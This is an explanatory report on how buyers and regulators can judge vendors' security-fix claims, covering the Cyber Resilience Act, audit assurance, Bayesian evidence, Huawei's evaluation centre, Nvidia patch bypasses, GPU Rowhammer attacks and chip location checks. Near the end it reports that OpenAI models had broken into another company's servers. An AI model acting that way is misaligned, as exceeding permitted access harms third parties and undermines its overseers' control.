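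These terms are stricter than anything in ALC_FLR, because the assessor must check what the company does as well as its written procedures, and must repeat the assessment. They come closer to the sustained improvement that the HCSEC Oversight Board wanted from Huawei. But the FTC receives the assessments and customers normally don't, so a buyer knows only that D-Link is under assessment. A large buyer could write similar terms into a contract and ask to see the results. Auditors have formal levels of assurance for how deeply an assessor must look before giving an opinion.

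### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes parts of vulnerability handling a legal duty for anyone who sells connected hardware or software in the EU. The duties begin at different times.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report to the authorities when they learn that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report with details of the fix within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. They must also inform affected users. Severe security incidents have a similar timetable. The reporting duty covers products already on the market as well as new ones.

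The duty to report depends on actual attacks, so failed repairs like Supermicro's would not trigger it if the vendor knew of no malicious use. The final report is also due early. When Binarly reported its last two bypasses to Supermicro, the deadline for a final report on the fixes they defeated would already have passed.

The broader duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to:

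- sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities
- keep a list of at least the main software components in each product
- remedy vulnerabilities without delay, and test products regularly
- separate security updates from updates that add features, where this is technically feasible
- publish information about each vulnerability once they have fixed it
- support a product for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time
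- keep each security update available for at least ten years.

Some of these requirements will help outsiders check repairs. Anyone comparing two versions of a firmware file will find the security change more easily if the vendor has not mixed it with new features. They will also be able to download updates that vendors might now withdraw. The component list would help reveal old copies of a library such as OpenSSL, but the manufacturer need not publish it and has to give it only to authorities that ask.

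The Act also sets fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of its main duties. The reporting duty has been in force since September, but the fines apply only from December 2027, so the Act itself does not yet penalise failures to report. Manufacturers will assess their own compliance for most products. Only certain categories, such as firewalls and tamper-resistant chips, will need an outside body to examine them.

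## How much evidence is enough, and who must supply it

A buyer rarely has complete evidence that a fix works. It may have a comparison of the old and new firmware, a test of one board that found no defect, and a report from a laboratory that the vendor paid, but it must still decide whether to keep the equipment in service. Auditors have standard terms for how sure they are of a conclusion, and safety engineers and statisticians have methods for combining incomplete evidence.

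### Levels of assurance in auditing

ISAE 3000 is an international standard for auditors who check something other than past accounts, such as a company's compliance with a law. The revised text, IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, defines two levels:

- Reasonable assurance: the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of endorsing a seriously wrong statement acceptably low. The conclusion is positive, for example that the company has installed the fix on its servers.
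- Limited assurance: the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk. The conclusion is only that nothing the auditor saw suggests the statement is seriously wrong.

To check that a fix is installed, an auditor giving limited assurance might question the engineers and look at their monthly totals. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would probably also test a sample of servers. Even then, the auditor could not be certain, because auditors rely on samples and their own judgement.

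The standard doesn't set a percentage for either level of assurance. Under the standard, auditors should seek more assurance when a wrong conclusion would do more harm. Limited assurance can range from barely useful to just short of reasonable assurance, so the auditor's report must summarise the work behind it.

Two of the standard's other rules would suit a review of a security fix. An auditor can give separate conclusions at different levels of assurance, so a reviewer could offer reasonable assurance that the fix is installed and limited assurance that no variants remain. An auditor who cannot get the necessary evidence must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. A reviewer could do the same if the vendor refused to show the source code.

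### What the Huawei board meant by "limited assurance"

The reports on Huawei's British evaluation centre use both terms, but for different things. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence under ISAE 3000 and concluded that its controls provided "reasonable assurance" of meeting their objectives. The HCSEC Oversight Board used "limited assurance" when judging, on the NCSC's advice, whether Britain could manage the long-term risks of Huawei's equipment.

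The reviewers had worked for years and found serious defects, but anyone who knows the audit term could easily misread the Board's phrase to mean that they had checked lightly and found nothing wrong. An auditor with similar findings would probably have given an adverse conclusion, which states that the claim is wrong.

The HCSEC Oversight Board had its own scale for its assessments but never defined the steps. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded without reservation that the risks had been "sufficiently mitigated". The Board lowered its assessment in 2018 and kept it at that level in the next two reports.

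The Board's 2020 report also explains the phrase in two ways. The main conclusions apply it to whether Britain can manage the risks, while a later passage applies it to whether the centre can keep supplying security information to the people who manage them. These questions could have different answers, since a centre can supply excellent information about equipment that is too poor for its risks to be managed. The Board said the phrase was not a comment on how secure British networks were at the time.

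The reviewers could give even limited assurance only because they understood the defects fairly well. With that knowledge, the NCSC could tell Huawei what to fix in an emergency, as it did once in 2019. A buyer may therefore be able to manage a product with many known faults better than one that nobody has examined.

### An assurance case for a firmware fix

An assurance case sets out the reasons for believing a claim so that others can look for gaps. It divides a main claim into sub-claims, gives evidence for each, and explains how the evidence supports them. NCSC's *Making principles based assurance a reality* describes how the agency uses this structure for its own product assessments.

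*Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Bloomfield and Rushby, adds an active search for defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine the case if correct. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, which may still be true.

Suppose the buyer in the invented BMC example wants to show that attackers can no longer exploit the missing length check on its 400 servers. The buyer can use the seven parts of a remediation claim as the sub-claims.

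| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt | State of the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | The vendor's account fits the old firmware | A second fault may contribute to the attack | Resolved: an examiner traced every step of the attack |
| Removal | The new firmware has a length check | The check may accept negative numbers | Resolved: the device rejects −1 |
| Variants | A skilled search found nothing | The tester used only one of three board models | Open |
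| No new harm | Logins work normally | The update may have switched off another protection | Resolved: the other protections still work |
| Coverage | The vendor has corrected firmware for current boards | Twelve older servers have no corrected firmware | Mitigated: the buyer isolates them |
| Installation | The other 388 servers send signed reports of the new version | Someone with physical access could forge a report | Accepted: the servers are in the buyer's guarded building |
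| Process | The vendor has new coding rules | No later product shows whether engineers follow them | Open |

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the Assurance 2.0 method to AI, says the method allows a reviewer to refute a doubt, mitigate it or accept it as a remaining risk. Accepting a doubt is legitimate if the reviewer records it and the person who bears the risk agrees.

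Two doubts in the table are still open. The doubt about process concerns future products, so the buyer can leave it until the next purchase. But the doubt about variants affects the main claim, so the buyer should have the search repeated on the other two models. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that a case gains claims and evidence as its writers deal with doubts. If the vendor releases another update, several answers in the last column will need checking again.

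Such a table can be turned into a score. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one, the Baconian probability, which gives the number of resolved doubts and the total. This case scores three out of seven if only fully resolved doubts count. The score summarizes unfinished work fairly, but it measures confidence poorly because it counts a fatal doubt the same as a trivial one. A vendor could also raise its score by listing easy doubts and answering them. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports Bloomfield and Rushby's argument that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case.

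They also recommend a counter-case, which is an argument for the opposite claim. For the BMC, a colleague would use the same evidence to argue that the fix is incomplete. Evidence that fits both arguments equally well does not help to choose between them, even if it looks impressive in the vendor's report.

### Combining two test results

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in light of evidence, expresses that comparison in numbers. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that out of 1,000 repairs like the vendor's, 700 are complete and 300 leave some form of the attack open. Before any test, the repair has a 70% chance of being complete.

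If 700 of 1,000 claimed repairs are complete, a repair chosen at random has a 70% chance of being complete. Testing the repair with the original attack and seeing it fail raises that chance only to 74%. The attack would fail against all 700 complete repairs, but also against 240 (80%) of the 300 incomplete ones, because most vendors at least block the reported attack. So 940 repairs would pass the test, of which 700 are complete.

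A skilled tester then searches for variants and finds nothing. The same search would find nothing in 30% of the 240 incomplete repairs, or 72. Now 700 of 772 are complete:

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 91%

The search adds far more evidence than the first test because an incomplete repair is much less likely to pass the search. If the search had found a working variant, the repair would certainly be incomplete and the calculation would be unnecessary.

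The 91% figure depends on the search being equally good at finding every kind of incomplete repair that passed the first test. Suppose both testers used the same board model, and 120 of the 240 incomplete repairs fail only on other models. The search would miss all of those and 30% of the other 120, or 36. That would leave 156 incomplete repairs instead of 72, and the chance of a complete repair would fall to 82%.

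The result also falls if the vendor chose a less skilled tester, who misses 70% of incomplete repairs.

| Evidence | Incomplete repairs that pass, out of 300 | Chance that the repair is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack fails | 240 | 74% |
| Skilled, independent search also finds nothing | 72 | 91% |
| Search has the same blind spot as the first test | 156 | 82% |
| Vendor chose a weaker tester | 168 | 81% |
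| Both problems | 204 | 77% |

A vendor can get a misleading result even from good testers by hiring several and publishing only a clean report. If each of three testers independently misses 30% of incomplete repairs, the chance that at least one will miss a given incomplete repair is about 66%. The published report then justifies about 82% confidence that the repair is complete, instead of the 91% it would justify if the vendor had hired only one tester. Buyers should therefore ask for every report the vendor commissioned on the repair.

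The result also depends on the starting figure. A buyer whose vendor has already issued two failed repairs might start at 40%, and the same two clean results would then raise the chance to only 74%. Nobody can know these figures precisely, so the calculation is mainly useful for finding which assumption the decision depends on.

Whether a 91% chance of a complete repair is enough depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose an attack would cost the buyer $2 million, and an attacker has a 20% chance of striking within a year if the repair is incomplete. The expected loss is about $37,000. If the buyer can block the attack for a year by spending $20,000 to isolate the servers, it should do so. Isolation stops being worthwhile once the chance of a complete repair exceeds 95%. A second search as good as the first, by a tester using different methods, would raise that chance to 97%.

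### The burden of proof

The HCSEC Oversight Board put the burden of proof on Huawei. It required "sustained evidence" of better engineering, verified by HCSEC and the NCSC, before it would raise its assessment.

A vendor could fairly object to a demand for a flawless product, because nobody can prove the absence of defects. But the NCSC asked for ordinary good industry practice, which a vendor can demonstrate. Huawei could show, for instance, that its developers followed its own coding rules.

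The objection applies more strongly to the word "sustained". In 2020 the Board wanted evidence from multiple versions of multiple products but did not specify how many. When the standard is undefined, reviewers can always tell a vendor that it needs to do more. They can avoid this by agreeing with the vendor in advance on the number of releases and the measurements, without disclosing which products they will examine, so that the vendor cannot prepare only those.

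Vendors can also object to a standard that depends on their nationality. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) did not mention nationality, but it called for "higher common standards" across the industry. Britain did treat vendors differently. The HCSEC Oversight Board describes a January 2020 framework for vendors that the government considered a heightened risk, with a separate plan for each one, overseen by the NCSC.

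The vendor is right that a length check works the same way in any country, so the test for whether a defect is fixed should be the same for every vendor. But a buyer may reasonably demand more evidence from a vendor that has a record of failed repairs or that a hostile government could pressure. Either would justify starting the calculation below 70%. Nationality is at most a rough guide to the risk of government pressure, and is not evidence about competence.

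The vendor can supply most of the evidence more easily than anyone else, because it already has the source code, the test records and the list of reported attacks. The evidence also has to address security specifically, because a reliable product can still be easy to attack. Huawei pointed out that its products had served 3 billion people and performed above the industry average for stability and reliability, but this does not show that they were secure.

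Someone independent then has to examine what the vendor supplies. The IAASB lists threats to an auditor's independence that apply equally to security reviewers, including fees, a long association with the client, and reviewing one's own earlier work. It also requires auditors to ask for a written statement that the client has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. An auditor with good reason to doubt the signers' honesty must reconsider the other evidence they supplied. A buyer could ask a vendor for a similar statement covering every known variant of an attack.

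Britain now has a scheme that divides the work in this way. NCSC's *Assuring technology* describes approved test facilities that independently check a product's resilience, giving vendors a result they can show customers. The facilities assess evidence against published requirements, which partly provides the common standard Huawei wanted. Under NCSC's *Cyber Resilience Testing Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025), a vendor that has already passed an assessment of its development practices need not submit that evidence again for each product, but should state that it is relevant. A buyer should ask how old the earlier assessment is.

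### Decisions short of acceptance or rejection

While a buyer waits for more complete evidence, it can take temporary measures to limit the damage a failed fix would do. The buyer should state what evidence would end each measure. Otherwise, the measure can last for years, and the vendor has less reason to supply the evidence.

| Decision | When it makes sense | Evidence that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
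| Conditional approval | The main claims hold but a doubt remains | An answer to the doubt brings full approval; a bypass ends the approval |
| Isolation in the network | The repair is unproven and the buyer can block the attacker's route | A clean independent search and proof of installation |
| Deadline | The vendor agrees that work remains | Finished work that a reviewer has checked |
| Retesting | An update has changed the repaired code | Clean results on the new version, from attacks that still work on the vulnerable one |
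| Replacement | The hardware cannot run the fix, or its support is ending | A tested fix for the existing hardware, with a commitment to support it |
| Exclusion | Repairs keep failing, or nobody can examine them | Restored access and sound repairs over several releases |

A buyer could combine these decisions by isolating the servers, giving the vendor 60 days to fix the password-reset routine, and retesting before reconnecting them. If the vendor misses the deadline, the buyer can start replacing the servers without debating the whole decision again.

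Britain used most of these measures with Huawei. Operators designed their networks so that attackers could not easily reach most of the equipment. The NCSC agreed a deadline for redesigning the broadband product's security, and the centre re-examined the product's rewritten code. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board, some repairs required new hardware because the old processors or memory were inadequate. The Board had no power over what operators bought, so each operator had to manage the risk in its own network.

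The government could also restrict Huawei equipment without excluding it. In January 2020 it allowed the equipment in 5G networks up to a cap of 35%, as TechRadar's *UK security experts criticise Huawei practices again* reports. A cap limits the harm from a bad repair without requiring anyone to show that the repair is good. In July the government decided to exclude the equipment, starting with a ban on purchases from the end of the year.

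By then the NCSC was worried that American trade rules would hamper its reviews, and Huawei could not have resolved that worry just by writing better code. To lift its advice against buying certain products, the NCSC would have needed evidence that reviewers could still examine the redesigned versions properly.

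## AI accelerators and the servers that hold them

A company that buys an AI server has to judge fixes from several vendors. The accelerator, the chip that does most of the calculation, is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) from Nvidia or AMD. The server's maker, its firmware suppliers and its software developers also release fixes, and a good fix to one part does little to secure the others.

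### The parts of an AI server

Six parts need separate checks:

- Accelerator silicon: the circuits of the chip, which nobody can change after manufacture.
- Accelerator firmware: signed software that runs on small processors inside the chip and controls its start-up, memory and power.
- Driver: the software through which the server's operating system and programs use the accelerator.
- Container software: the tools that connect containers to the accelerator. A container packages a program with the files it needs, and several customers' containers may share one operating system.
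- BMC: the small computer that administers the server.
- Network cards: the cards that link servers into one large system. They run their own firmware and can read and write the server's memory.

| Part | Nvidia products | AMD products | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | Closed | Closed | Attack a working chip |
| Accelerator firmware | Closed | Closed | Compare versions, if the files are not encrypted |
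| Driver | Kernel part open, most of the rest closed | Mostly open | Read the patch where the source is public |
| Container software | Open | Open | Read, rebuild and attack the patched version |
| BMC | Depends on the server; some use the open-source OpenBMC | Depends on the server | Compare versions and test the device |
| Network cards | Linux drivers open, firmware closed | Linux drivers open, firmware closed | Read driver patches and test the card |

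Nvidia published the source code for the kernel part of its driver in 2022, but by then it had moved much of the driver's work into closed firmware that runs on the GPU. A reader of the public code may therefore see only part of a repair. AMD's driver fixes are easier to check because more of the software is open. For firmware, customers of both companies are in much the same position as Supermicro's customers, who received signed binaries and relied on Binarly to discover that two repairs had failed.

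Many users of AI servers rent them and can inspect less than an owner can. A tenant can normally read the driver's version but cannot examine the BMC or the network cards' firmware, and may not control the accelerator's protections. Researchers who rented Nvidia GPUs found that the cloud provider gave them no way to turn on error correction, the defence Nvidia recommends against a known attack on the GPUs' memory.

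### A container patch that needed a second patch

In September 2024, Nvidia released a fix for CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in its Container Toolkit with a severity score of 9.0. When a container starts, the toolkit places driver files inside it so that programs running there can use the GPU. Researchers at the security firm Wiz had found that a malicious container could make the toolkit give it access to the server's own files, and could then take control of the server. On a shared machine, the attacker could then read other customers' data and models.

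The flaw let an attacker change what a file's location referred to after the toolkit had checked it but before the toolkit used it. Nvidia's first patch, version 1.16.2, did not block every way to do this. Researchers found a bypass, tracked as CVE-2025-23359, which Nvidia fixed in version 1.17.4 in February 2025. The security company Trend Micro also published an analysis of why the first patch was incomplete.

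For more than four months, a customer could install the recommended version, pass any patch presence test for CVE-2024-0132, and still run a vulnerable server. This happened even though the toolkit's source code is public. Anyone could read the change and attack the patched version on an ordinary machine, which made the failure easier to find, but someone still had to do that work.

The second repair also turned off by default the feature that copied certain libraries out of the container. According to Trend Micro, turning that feature back on makes the server vulnerable again, so a buyer checking this repair needs to look at the settings as well as the version number. Clusters that install the toolkit through another Nvidia product, the GPU Operator, needed an update to that product too.

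In July 2025 Wiz disclosed another container escape in the same toolkit. It had a different cause from the earlier flaws, so it isn't evidence that their repairs failed. It is some evidence against a claim that Nvidia had fixed the practice that led to such flaws, though three serious vulnerabilities in a year could also mean that researchers had started looking harder.

### Error correction as a defence against memory attacks

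Some hardware defects have no patch, and the vendor instead advises customers to turn on a protection the product already has. Nvidia did this in 2025 for Rowhammer, an attack on memory chips.

Memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, and the bits are arranged in rows. A Rowhammer attacker accesses certain rows so quickly that neighbouring rows leak charge and some of their bits flip. Memory makers have added a defence that tracks heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours before bits flip. Attackers get round it by also accessing many decoy rows, so that the defence fails to track the rows used in the attack.

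In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU, the Nvidia A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They flipped only eight bits across the four sections of memory they attacked, but a single flip in the right place reduced the accuracy of image-recognition models by 56% to 80%. They reported the problem to Nvidia on 15 January 2025. Nvidia confirmed it and advised customers to enable error-correcting code (ECC).

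ECC stores extra check bits with the data, apparently one byte for every 16 bytes on these cards. These bits let the GPU correct one flipped bit in a 16-byte block and detect, but not correct, two. If three bits flip, the GPU may "correct" the wrong bit and pass on corrupted data without a warning.

GPUHammer tested cards with ECC switched off and left tests with ECC on for later work. Confidence in ECC therefore depended on the inference that GPU attacks produced so few flips that two would almost never land in the same block. If n flips fall at random among N blocks, the expected number of pairs that share a block is about n²/2N. Because the number of flips is squared, an attack that produces a thousand times as many flips should produce a million times as many double errors.

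*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports how far the attacks advanced on the A6000. The last column applies the formula to the paper's figures, at about 67 million blocks per gigabyte.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off | Expected double errors per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | 0.000002 |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | 0.00002 |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | 0.004 |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | 98 |

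The formula is crude but seems to work. It predicts about 265 double errors for the four memory sections that the team attacked on another card, the A5000, and the team found 306.

GPUThor is much stronger than earlier attacks because of two discoveries about the hardware. The first is that GPUs merge repeated requests for the same data, which had weakened the earlier attacks. The researchers avoided this by spreading requests across separate groups of threads and different parts of a row. They also found that the memory's defence acts only about once in 72 refresh intervals, while earlier teams had assumed it acted in every one. This let them spend most of their time on the rows that mattered and use decoys only in the last of every six intervals.

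They then switched ECC on and attacked the A6000 again. It had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one crashed the GPU until somebody reset it. A reset can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud. The attackers could also take over the system. After detecting a double error, the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop, and the attacker's program can use the corrupted data in that time. Some triple errors got past ECC completely.

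Nvidia's advice was reasonable against the attacks known in 2025, and TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* notes that GPUHammer and GPUBreach stopped working once a user enabled ECC. But researchers had already defeated similar error-correcting codes in ordinary computer memory, where bit flips are more common. A buyer could have asked in 2025 whether ECC removed the cause of the flips, and the correct answer would have been that it only coped with a weak attack.

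A second protection, the input–output memory management unit (IOMMU), had a similar history. It limits which parts of the server's main memory a device can reach. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* recommends it as the alternative to ECC, and it stops one 2026 attack, GeForge. But another attack, GPUBreach, took control of the system with the IOMMU switched on.

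Many customers never had ECC protection. *GPUBreach* (2026) found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. ECC slows a card by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory, which explains why they left it off.

All of these results concern cards with GDDR6 memory. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers tested 25 such GPUs and found most of them vulnerable, but could not yet compromise cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7. The largest AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory instead, and when *GPUBreach* appeared in May 2026, nobody had demonstrated an attack on the versions in current server GPUs. This gives their owners only limited reassurance, because GPU attacks went from eight bit flips to a working takeover with ECC enabled in little more than a year. Nvidia's notice suggests that several generations of GPU may be affected.

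The GPUThor team reported its findings to Nvidia on 29 April 2026, and also informed Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division. Nvidia asked the team not to go public until 25 August, when the company planned to publish a security notice. During those four months, customers who followed Nvidia's advice had no public warning that it was insufficient.

### Nvidia's attestation service

A buyer can check which firmware an Nvidia GPU runs by using Nvidia's remote attestation service. According to Nvidia's description of Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring large collections of GPUs, a program on the server collects signed measurements from each GPU and sends them to the service, which returns a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence repeats the check daily or when the customer asks.

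Nvidia writes the firmware, certifies the keys, creates the reference values when it builds the firmware, and compares a GPU's measurements with those values. The comparison is a convenient way to find a GPU whose firmware somebody else has altered or, if the service enforces a minimum version, one that missed an update. But a GPU would also pass if Nvidia's own build contained a mistake or a back door.

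As long as the firmware's source is closed, customers can't replace Nvidia's reference values with an independent reviewer's. Nvidia could partly make up for this by having an outside reviewer sign the hash of each release, as in the OCP S.A.F.E. programme, or by putting every reference value in a permanent public log. Large customers could also compare the values they receive, which would reveal whether Nvidia had given one of them a special version of the firmware.

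According to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, a guide for administrators, Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell and newer GPUs. The software also monitors the older Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, H200 and H20, but without signed proof. The limit seems to be in the software, because researchers have demonstrated location checks that use an H100's ability to prove its identity.

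Customers who use Nvidia's confidential computing, which protects data from the server's operator, have to check the main processor too. The GPU works together with a protected area in that processor, such as one created by Intel's TDX, and the GPU's report could show no problems even if the processor lacked Intel's February 2026 fixes.

### The H20 dispute

In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an accelerator designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. The regulator suspected that the chip could report its location or be shut down remotely. It asked Nvidia to explain the risk and submit supporting documents, but it didn't name a defect that Nvidia could fix.

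The suspicion arose partly because members of Congress had proposed two months earlier that exported chips carry location checks. Nvidia answered on 5 August in a post by its chief security officer, David Reber. TechRepublic quotes his central claim: "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." Reber argued that a hidden control would give attackers a permanent weakness to exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found flaws.

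These are good reasons for a company not to build a back door, but they aren't evidence that it hasn't built one. Windows Central says that a company with a back door would have published the same denial, especially if it wanted to reassure a large foreign customer.

The dispute produced no public technical finding. The regulator did not publicly demonstrate a back door, and if Nvidia supplied documents in private, neither side published them. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and within weeks the press reported that Nvidia had told suppliers to pause work on it. China had commercial reasons to favour its own chip makers as well as security concerns, so its decision is weak evidence that the chip contains a back door.

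### Why a denial is harder to check than a repair

An examiner checking a claim to have fixed a named defect knows where to look. For CVE-2024-0132, the affected software and the attack were both known, and there was an old version on which the attack worked. Nvidia's denial, by contrast, covers every circuit and every line of firmware in all its GPUs, and the examiner has no existing attack to start from.

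A hidden function may also do nothing until it receives a secret signal. Suppose a chip shuts down when it receives one particular 64-bit number. A tester trying a billion numbers a second would need nearly 600 years to try them all. The formula for clean trials does not help here, because anyone who knows the number needs only one attempt.

The meaning of "back door" is also unclear. Nvidia can sign new firmware for chips it has already sold, and few engineers would call this a back door, since the owner decides whether to install the update. But a government that distrusts Nvidia, or the American authorities who could pressure it, might care more about Nvidia's ability to sign new firmware than about anything in the chip when it was sold. Even a true denial of back doors covers only the firmware that exists at the time of the denial.

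One reproducible demonstration of a back door would disprove Nvidia's denial, and the Chinese state has many H20s and capable laboratories. It has not shown one, which counts slightly in Nvidia's favour. But a government that found a back door might prefer to keep quiet and study it, so its silence is weaker evidence than a university's would be.

Nvidia could make its denial easier to test by splitting it into narrower claims. A customer could test a claim that the chip needs no outside connection by running one in an isolated room for months. Network monitoring could test a claim that the chip sends nothing out, because a GPU normally has to send data through a server or network equipment that its owner controls. Testing a claim that the firmware accepts only a published list of commands would require a source review, and testing a claim that all customers get the same firmware would require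 a public log of hashes. A chip could pass all four tests and still contain a hidden function in its circuits, but an attacker would have fewer ways to add one or use it.

### The demand for location checks

American officials want to know where exported accelerators are because smugglers have moved many of them into China through other countries. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original text, quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported chips, "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate". Chipmakers would also have to report signs that chips had reached forbidden users.

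The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December the leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that package, so the requirement was not yet law. The version Eastland describes would accept either location tracking or an inventory-monitoring system.

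Nvidia objects to the requirement on security grounds, with Reber arguing that a built-in control would be "a gift to hackers". In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also called the proposed mechanisms untested and potentially unworkable.

Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that the company could certainly do the tracking. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which reports on his interview with *MIT Technology Review*, adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. This is modest evidence, because it rests on Foster's memory of a conversation and he is campaigning for the bill.

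Nvidia's software is better evidence. In December 2025 Nvidia introduced what became Fleet Intelligence, which can estimate a GPU's location from the data it sends and from network delays. Nvidia said at the time that the service was optional and that its GPUs had no hardware tracking. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run the software, so they could prove to Commerce Department auditors which chips they had and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

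The requirement is compatible with Nvidia's denial of hardware tracking, because the customer installs the software and can remove it. It is much harder to reconcile with the argument that locating a chip may be infeasible, at least when the owner cooperates. The industry has more reason to doubt that the method would catch an owner who is trying to hide a chip.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no timetable and did not explain how auditors would verify a location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia announced no penalty for customers who fail to comply. Nvidia said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

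### How a chip can prove where it is

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the most discussed technique for verifying a chip's location. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the chip takes to return an answer signed with its own key.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. Suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives a valid answer from a chip after 10 milliseconds. The signal had to go both ways, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be on the Chinese mainland. If the answer takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, which is far enough to be in Shenzhen, but a busy network inside Malaysia could cause the same delay.

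The owner can delay a chip's answer but can't make a distant chip reply sooner, so a quick answer is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow answer doesn't show where the chip is. To cheat, the owner would have to copy the chip's key to a computer near the landmark, or move the chip between checks. Extracting a key from an accelerator may be difficult, but the physical attacks on server processors in 2025 are a reason not to assume it is impossible for the machine's owner.

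The method needs no new circuit if the chip can already sign a challenge. This weakens part of Nvidia's security objection, which was to hidden controls built into the hardware. But someone still has to protect the landmark servers and the records of where every chip is.

### Checking that a location feature works

A government could test the feature the same way it would test a repair, starting with a case that should trigger an alarm. With the owners' consent, officials could move registered GPUs to another country without telling the team that operates the system, then count how many moves the system detects. If it detected all of 59 independent moves, officials could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of moves of that kind.

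A second team should attack the system as a smuggler would. It could resend old answers, alter the agent, route traffic through another country, or swap a registered GPU for a different one. The swap would be easiest with Hopper GPUs, because Fleet Intelligence has no signed proof of their identity. This gap matters because two Hopper GPUs, the H100 and H200, are among the chips that worry American officials.

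The most common way to evade the monitoring software is probably to switch it off. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that smugglers could decline to use an optional tool. The new requirement helps with customers who have a continuing relationship with Nvidia, but a shell company that disappears after one purchase has little to lose. GPUs also stop reporting for legitimate reasons. If 1% of 100,000 GPUs are off for repair on a given day, 1,000 don't report, which is within the range of illegal shipments that Transformer's expert on smuggling gives, from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

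Inspectors must then visit sites in person. They should choose the sites themselves, check some that report normally as well as those that have stopped reporting, and compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records. The bill, as Infobae describes it, would also accept inspections or sworn statements in place of a signal from the chip. These are easier to evade, but they give the audit evidence that does not depend on Nvidia's software.

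### Checking that it does nothing else

A foreign customer worries instead that a location feature might also copy data or disable the chip. The claim that it does neither is universal, like the H20 denial, but an examiner has less to check if the feature is a small program that the owner installs.

Nvidia has published the source code of the Fleet Intelligence agent and says the agent only reads information and cannot change the server's settings. An examiner can read the code, rebuild the agent and compare it with the one Nvidia distributes. Customers can also save a sample of the agent's output locally to see what it would send. The owner can limit the damage from anything the examiner missed by giving the agent few permissions and blocking every connection except the one to Nvidia's service.

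However, Nvidia's installation guide lists a proprietary package that the agent needs, so part of the software on the server is closed. The service that receives the data is also Nvidia's, and outsiders cannot tell from the agent's code who sees the data afterwards or how long Nvidia keeps them. A customer would need a contract and an audit to control that.

A feature built into the silicon would be harder for a smuggler to remove but also harder for a customer to inspect. The United States has reason to prefer a mechanism that the owner can't switch off, but a foreign buyer would find such a mechanism harder to trust. A signed answer to a timed challenge is a fair compromise, because it uses an ability the chip already has and reveals little beyond the chip's identity and approximate distance.

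That compromise may not last. The Chip Security Act would not let anyone disable a diverted chip, but Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027. It would require every advanced processor to verify a licence to operate. If it passed, Nvidia could no longer say that its chips have no kill switch, and a foreign buyer would have to establish that only an expired licence could trigger the switch.

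## AI developers' claims to have fixed their systems

AI developers also announce that they have fixed defects in their models and the computer systems around them. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI explained how it was correcting the failures that had let its models break into another company's servers a month earlier. Outsiders can check such claims with many of the methods that work for firmware, but methods that need source code or a readable patch do not work on a trained model, which has neither.

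### What a developer changes when it corrects a model

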